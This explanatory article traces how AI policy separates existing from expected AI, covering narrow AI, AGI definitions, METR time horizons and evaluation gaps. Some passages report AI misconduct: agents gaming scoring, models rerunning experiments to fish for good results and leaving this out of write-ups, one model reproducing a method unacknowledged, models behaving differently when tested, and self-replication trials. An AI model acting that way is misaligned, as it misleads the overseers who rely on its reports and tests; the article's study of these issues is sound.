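# Current AI and anticipated future AI in policy-making, from narrow AI to superintelligence

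## How policy came to separate existing AI from expected AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things that seem to require intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Governments that make AI policy have to decide how far to address existing systems and how far to address systems that people expect but nobody has yet built. A present capability is something an existing system demonstrably does under stated conditions, while an anticipated capability is something no known system can yet do but that people expect based on a forecast or an argument. A police force can count how often its face-recognition program picks out the wrong person, but nobody can count the errors of a machine that outthinks every human expert, because no such machine is known to exist.

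For most of AI's history, existing systems each did a single task, and systems that could do many were only expected. Some existing systems can now do many tasks, and much of the present difficulty in AI policy follows from that.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a question into a paragraph of text. Most models today are made by machine learning, in which the computer derives rules from examples instead of programmers writing them by hand. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a US government report, gives the example of a company that wants to detect fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins and marks each one as fraudulent or honest. It uses some as a training set and sets the rest aside as a test set. The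 model's parameters are like knobs whose positions determine the rule it applies. Training adjusts them until the rule scores well on the training set, by a measure the company has chosen beforehand. The test set then shows whether the rule also works on log-ins that were not used in training.

The large models of the 2020s follow the same principle on a much larger scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with input from more than 30 countries, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Developers then combine one or more models with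 other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content, to make an AI system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

Lawmakers use the number of additions and multiplications that chips perform during training as a rough measure of a model's scale. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 of these operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A hundred thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second without pause, would take just under twelve days to reach that number.

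In ordinary policy usage, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. A general-purpose model is therefore not always a frontier model, and a model can lose that status without changing if a better one appears. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and includes agents and robots that developers build on such models.

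An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Developers build one by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives a model a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. While a chatbot may suggest how to repair a faulty program and leave the repair to the user, an agent can find the fault, change the code, run the tests and start again if they fail.

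### From the Dartmouth proposal to "narrow AI"

The field's founders aimed at general intelligence from the start. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposers thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer. They acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow, but considered their own inability to write the right programs the greater obstacle.

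According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, the dominant approach of the time. The name did not distinguish what machines already did from what they might one day do, and in 1955 almost all of it was still in the future. In September 2026, President Trump argued at the United Nations for calling frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

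General intelligence proved far harder to build than the founders of AI had hoped. Pennachin and Goertzel review several early attempts in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The General Problem Solver split a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them. The Cyc project, begun in the mid-1980s, employed a large staff to write down human common sense in formal logic. It produced a useful database and a specialised reasoning program, but moved away from general intelligence. Predictions were also too optimistic. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

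Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the subject, that mainstream researchers turned to problems in particular domains during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had recognised how difficult the general problem was. The narrower approach succeeded in both chess and image recognition, although the programs built for one could not do the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. On a well-known test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

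The term "narrow AI" came from people who disliked the field's shift to specialised programs. Ben Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked it up from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He and Pennachin used it for most AI work at the time and contrasted it with "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined that term in 2002 as the title of a book, though Wang allows that others may have used it earlier. Wang adds that many in this group saw AGI as simply the original AI, renamed to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI.

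"Narrow" therefore began as a criticism and later became a category. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* criticizes narrow programs for running on their programmers' intelligence and having little of their own. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers something closer to a test: a system is narrow if a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it when the task or its setting changes a little. By that test, every AI system in practical use was narrow until very recently, so policy writers could use "narrow" for AI that existed and "general" for AI that did not without being inaccurate.

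### Two official documents, 2016 and 2023

The US executive branch adopted this vocabulary in October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses, praised the progress of narrow AI but saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It concluded that concerns about a general AI far beyond human intelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those concerns were justified. In either case, it argued, the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

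That argument depends on there being time to change course later. President Obama stated this assumption in a *Wired* interview, saying that later generations would "see it coming and figure it out" if general intelligence was three or five decades off. The committee's evidence on timing was weaker than its conclusion. The covering letter called machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years (by 2036). Yet the committee also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.

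Still, the committee's view was close to the professional opinion of its day. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of the written responses. The main American association of AI researchers reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. It warned that successes in narrow tasks had misled the public. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Andrew Critch of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the control of very powerful AI, disagreed. He argued that developers should not approach superintelligent machines by trial and error, so work on the theory had to begin beforehand. MIRI nonetheless called the government's conclusions "very promising", because they included money for long-term research.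 *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* was more critical, arguing that the government's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency.

The committee had also asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others would look for a single method that could do work that had previously required several, or for progress on particular technical problems, especially transferring learning from one application to another. The single method came first, in the form of the transformer, a design that most leading general-purpose models now share and that brought large gains in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. The house-cleaning robot had still not appeared at the end of 2025,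 when Bengio and colleagues finished collecting their evidence, so an official relying on that sign would have had no warning.

By November 2023, chatbots had introduced the public to general-purpose models, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. That month, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrow AI that could cause harm, whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of the day. The word "exceed" extended the definition to models that did not yet exist. The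 governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

In 2016, uncertainty about the future had been a reason to leave it out of current policy. At Bletchley, the governments treated the same uncertainty as a reason for urgency, since the capabilities of these models were "not fully understood" and so hard to predict. Their declaration mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. It treated expected AI as the next model in a series, which is easier for a government to plan for than a machine with a human-like mind. The governments resolved to build shared evidence and risk-based policies, and assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they created no legal duties. They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems to address, so the new concern was added to the older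 ones.

AI in December 2026 is well beyond what either document describes. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but mathematics that needs novel insight was still listed among the things AI could not do. A year later, agents complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than those they have released, as OpenAI already did at the Olympiad, where its model was an unreleased experiment.

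### What depends on the line

The line between existing and expected AI determines which systems a rule covers, what counts as evidence, and which body is responsible. A rule about the use of AI in banking, for example, would cover the log-in detector described above but not a new frontier model that nobody has yet put to any particular use. California's definition, by contrast, excludes the detector and covers any foundation model above the threshold, including models that nobody has begun to train.

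The evidence differs even more sharply. Harm from existing systems leaves records, and Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities robust. For risks from future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Officials who require records of harm before acting cannot address anticipated risks, but if they act on theory, they may impose useless or harmful rules. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. Models that companies use only internally complicate it further, because outsiders know little about them and regulators may only be able to predict capabilities that company staff can already demonstrate.

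Existing AI is usually the responsibility of the agency that already regulates the activity it is used for. The 2016 committee wanted officials to first check whether existing rules were adequate, and it left self-driving cars and drones to the Department of Transportation. A capability that is not yet in any product has no such regulator. The chair's statement from Bletchley (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as backing joint work on testing "the next generation" of models for risks to security and society. China, which had joined the declaration, is not on that list.

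International scientific advice has split along similar lines. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a broader scope. These emerging risks still include some present harms, such as scams that use AI-generated content, which are already well documented.

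## What it means to say that AI can do something now

Whether an AI system can do a task now depends on the conditions, but the word "can" does not specify them. Someone who says that AI can do a task may mean that a system has done it once, does it at a known rate in a test, would do it with a better setup, or does it reliably in ordinary work. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one may be true while another is false.

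### Four meanings of "can"

A single success shows that a task is possible for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI left this example out of the model's 81-page system card, the document describing its abilities and risks. An outsider who hears of one success cannot tell how many failures came before it or how much help the system had.

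Testers measure how often a system succeeds by giving it many tasks, or the same task many times. The resulting rate applies to those tasks and that set-up, and a different set-up can change it greatly. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case involving ARC, a benchmark of puzzles. The official test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its older moves as well. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the older moves instead of dropping them raised the same model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

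Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools or further training. A passed test shows that a system can do the task, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it can't, because the system might have passed with better elicitation.

Ordinary use is harder for AI than most tests because people give vague instructions, the work depends on recent events, and there is no marking scheme.

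Which claim matters depends on the decision. If officials worry that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, they need to know what a determined user could get it to do, because one success could be enough. A hospital that wants software to read its scans needs to know the error rate on its own patients, which a single impressive diagnosis doesn't show.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a widely shared measure of present capability called the time horizon, which expresses a test result as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

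METR first times skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses experts' estimates instead.

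METR then tests the AI, starting with an elicitation step in which staff choose scaffolding for the model and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They run the agent six times, independently, on each task in a larger, separate set and check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. This gives a success rate for each task, which METR compares with how long the task takes humans.

Finally, METR fits a curve to these results. Its usual form is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever the value of b. If b is 1, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and on 80 percent of tasks only when they are a quarter as long as its horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then be 80 percent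 reliable on two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

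In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By early 2026, METR's test suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which success falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Otherwise that length lies beyond most of the data, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

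METR responded by adding longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days for a person.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The rate of growth changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's horizon anywhere from one hour to a little over five.

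Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it scored the runs. The growth of time horizons, which many forecasters extrapolate, is better established than any single value.

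### Agents and open-ended research

A program can check the answers to the tasks behind the 27-hour figure. Developers can also use such checks in post-training, so one would expect AI to improve fastest on these tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have accelerated similarly on work that is harder to check.

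METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Two studies from 2026 tested models' judgment over a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

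Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but also made training much slower. After correcting for that and leaving out improvements due to chance, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

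Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better. GPT-6 Astra, which rebuilt part of SDPO without acknowledging it, scored highest but still fell short of the original. Besides the difficulty of finding the idea, then, models had trouble carrying it out when it was already available to them.

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data in tables has changed, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent's paper received a 2 and the other's a 1, both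 clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' judgment was much weaker. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Each could ask another AI agent to review its drafts. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the research agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

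Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had themselves answered the same question another way. Still, a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding failed in much the same way. By December 2026, stronger models had replaced the models originally tested in both studies, so the scores describe AI as of mid-2026. It is harder to say what the scores imply, because Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress in frontier AI depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a number that a computer can check. If most progress comes from improving such numbers, agents could speed up AI development considerably without ever writing an acceptable paper.

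### Success rates in ordinary work

OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete tasks in its own research without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

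These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If three and six hours represent the two ranges, a curve of METR's form drawn through the October figures crosses 50 percent at about 2 hours 20 minutes and 80 percent at about 17 minutes. Two points are weak support for a curve, but the result is far below 27 hours.

The writer Naam (2026) centres his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on this gap. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI for comparable models, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He responds to several objections, including that Anthropic's models may be far ahead and that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible, which would lower the success rate without revealing any weakness in the agents.

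METR had given reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and the people it times are new to the work, as a freelancer would be. An experienced employee who knows the project could do many of the same tasks faster. METR also found that agents' results drop substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Naam's evidence therefore counts strongly against reading a time horizon as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office, but much less against the chart itself, which measures something narrower.

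### Why outsiders see only part of the present

Published tests give an incomplete picture of what AI can do now, because companies control much of what outsiders learn about their unreleased models. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was accelerating the company's research. The main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers still cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

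Released models also go unmeasured for a time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and does not test them all. In mid-2026, it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

Governments hide some uses of AI as well. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the most consequential uses in diplomacy and security are the least visible, because states keep their methods secret and suppliers have commercial reasons to disclose little. They screened nearly 80,000 research records for evaluations of AI on foreign-policy tasks and found 12 papers.

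Some models can tell when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that this had become more common. A model that behaves differently during a test may look safer or less capable than it is in use, and testers cannot correct for a difference they have not detected. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents they tested that the agents were being evaluated, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical.

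Researchers can disagree about what a model can do even when they have full access to it. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could replicate themselves, creating a separate working copy without human help. One succeeded in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory reached the opposite conclusion about the same models. Both groups could examine the models fully because anyone could download them. An official who read only one of the reports could have been misled without knowing that the evidence conflicted.

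*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes the lack of a "rigorous science of AI evaluation". It recommends that policymakers draw on several kinds of evidence and adopt policies that generate more. The lack of rigorous evaluation matters legally under capability thresholds, where a test result triggers a duty.

### The OECD's common scale

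The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to describe current AI in terms that officials can use. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, including language, problem-solving, creativity, social interaction, vision and the physical handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, the fifth being full human equivalence. The OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language, level 2 for problem-solving, and level 2 or 3 on the other scales.

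The OECD's indicators are much broader than METR's measure. An education ministry that wants to know which human skills AI is approaching will learn little from software tasks, while the OECD's scales cover social and physical abilities that few benchmarks test. This breadth makes the indicators less precise. The levels rest on expert judgment, and the steps between them are not necessarily equal. A rating of level 3 in language also doesn't show how often a particular system makes mistakes.

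The ratings also go out of date quickly. They describe systems from before AI's mathematical successes of 2025 and 2026, so the problem-solving rating should not guide decisions in December 2026.

### Can AI do scientific research?

Suppose a science minister asks four advisers this question. Most of the evidence concerns research on AI itself, which takes place entirely on computers. Chemists also need a laboratory, so even the most favourable answer may not apply to chemistry.

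One adviser says that AI has already written a paper that passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana entered three manuscripts by its AI Scientist system in blind review at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. The adviser is right, but acceptance is a noisy signal of a paper's quality. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

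The next adviser looks at test rates and says no. Expert reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, and the best method from a model that had not seen SDPO achieved 15 percent of the human gain. When the company Prime Intellect tested research agents on a task with a measurable goal, it found that none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

A third adviser objects that nobody has yet elicited these models' best work. There is some support for this, because when Kirgis and colleagues ran the same projects with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the literature reviews were poor and the writing was much worse. More reasoning clearly helped, but the central failures were the same with and without it. So far, better elicitation has produced better papers, but experts would still reject them. We don't yet know whether a new set-up could change that or only a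 new model could.

The last adviser works at an AI company and says that AI does research there every day, under direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Reliability varies with the task. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

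The minister should ask each adviser what the task and set-up were, how many attempts were made and how much humans helped, and decide which answer fits the purpose. If the ministry is considering whether to fund laboratories in which agents choose the research questions, the rejected papers are the most relevant evidence. If it is worried about agents helping someone with a dangerous project, the engineering matters more, because a person with a plan may need only an agent that can carry it out.

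## Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The terms narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence classify a whole system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with people, whereas test results such as METR's cover particular tasks under stated conditions. Only "narrow AI" has a fairly settled meaning. Researchers and companies define AGI in several incompatible ways, so they may agree on what the frontier models of late 2026 can do but disagree on whether AGI exists.

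### What the terms measure

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks. The term describes breadth, so a narrow system can be extremely skilled. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than the best scientists, but it can't translate a sentence. A general model given a narrow job is still general. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a frontier model, for example, a customer may get it to write malicious code, and an inspector who tests only its answers about mortgages would not discover this.

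AGI matches humans across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which most people in the field would call superintelligence.

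The term AGI is older than the book that popularised it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used almost anywhere human intelligence is needed. Later definitions mostly kept the idea of broad use but dropped the comparison with the brain.

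The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 to separate two claims about computers and minds. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. The distinction concerns understanding rather than breadth of ability. A program that could only play chess would be strong AI in Searle's sense if it understood the game, while a machine that did every human job without understanding anything would not be. Others, including Kurzweil in 2005, used "strong AI" for machines with the full range of human intelligence, which made the term ambiguous.

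*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves consciousness out of its definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. Most regulators can leave it out too, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

### Five definitions of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate how well a system performs from how general it is. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

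| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
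| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, however good its best results are. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but did most other tasks less well, so they rated it Emerging AGI. They consider Competent AGI the closest match to what most earlier writers had meant by the term. A system that can do the tasks counts as AGI even if its developer never releases it. They rate autonomy on a separate scale.

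Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass, although they expected that share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a claim that it has arrived. It rates Morris and colleagues' definition highly for making generality explicit, but notes that there is no set procedure for revising the levels and that the choice of tests remains tied to Google DeepMind, which would therefore help judge its own models. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the scheme classes systems only as narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

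*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental ability. It measures this in ten domains derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which skills tend to go together in a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent is AGI.

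In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by putting very long documents in a model's working memory, and they connect the model to a search engine because its recall of facts is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is. They also warn that their total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

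Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, later proposed a similar profile of ten mental faculties, without a total score. They would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, using tests that developers have not seen. In March 2026, they found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, so nobody could yet fill in such a profile reliably.

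OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Unlike the definition from Morris and colleagues, this one requires autonomy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but accepts performance "at or above human level". A system that only equalled human workers would therefore count as AGI under RAND's definition but not under OpenAI's.

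Statisticians already measure economic value, which makes it a convenient basis for a definition. But the charter does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, however much intelligence it takes. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They place OpenAI's definition at their fourth level, well above Competent AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles the company published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, although OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

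Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar, which he calls minimal AGI. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast in December 2025, he described it as an AI agent that can do at least the mental tasks people can ordinarily do, a definition similar to one he had given earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that anything less would fail at things we expect of people. He uses "full AGI" to mean AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

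The Decoder describes Legg's proposed two-part test in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The system must first pass a broad set of tests of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get full access to it and search for weaknesses, and the system qualifies only if they find none after months of trying. This makes it hard to pass by training for the test, because the developer does not know what the teams will try. People would still have to agree on which tasks count as typical, such as whether to include reading music, which many adults can do but most cannot.

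Demis Hassabis, another co-founder and the head of Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full version. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis suggested an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, so a system could fail it and still do everything that Legg requires of minimal AGI. Hassabis and Legg could therefore disagree about whether a model is AGI while agreeing about what it can do.

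### Superintelligence and the argument for self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic account of superintelligence in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

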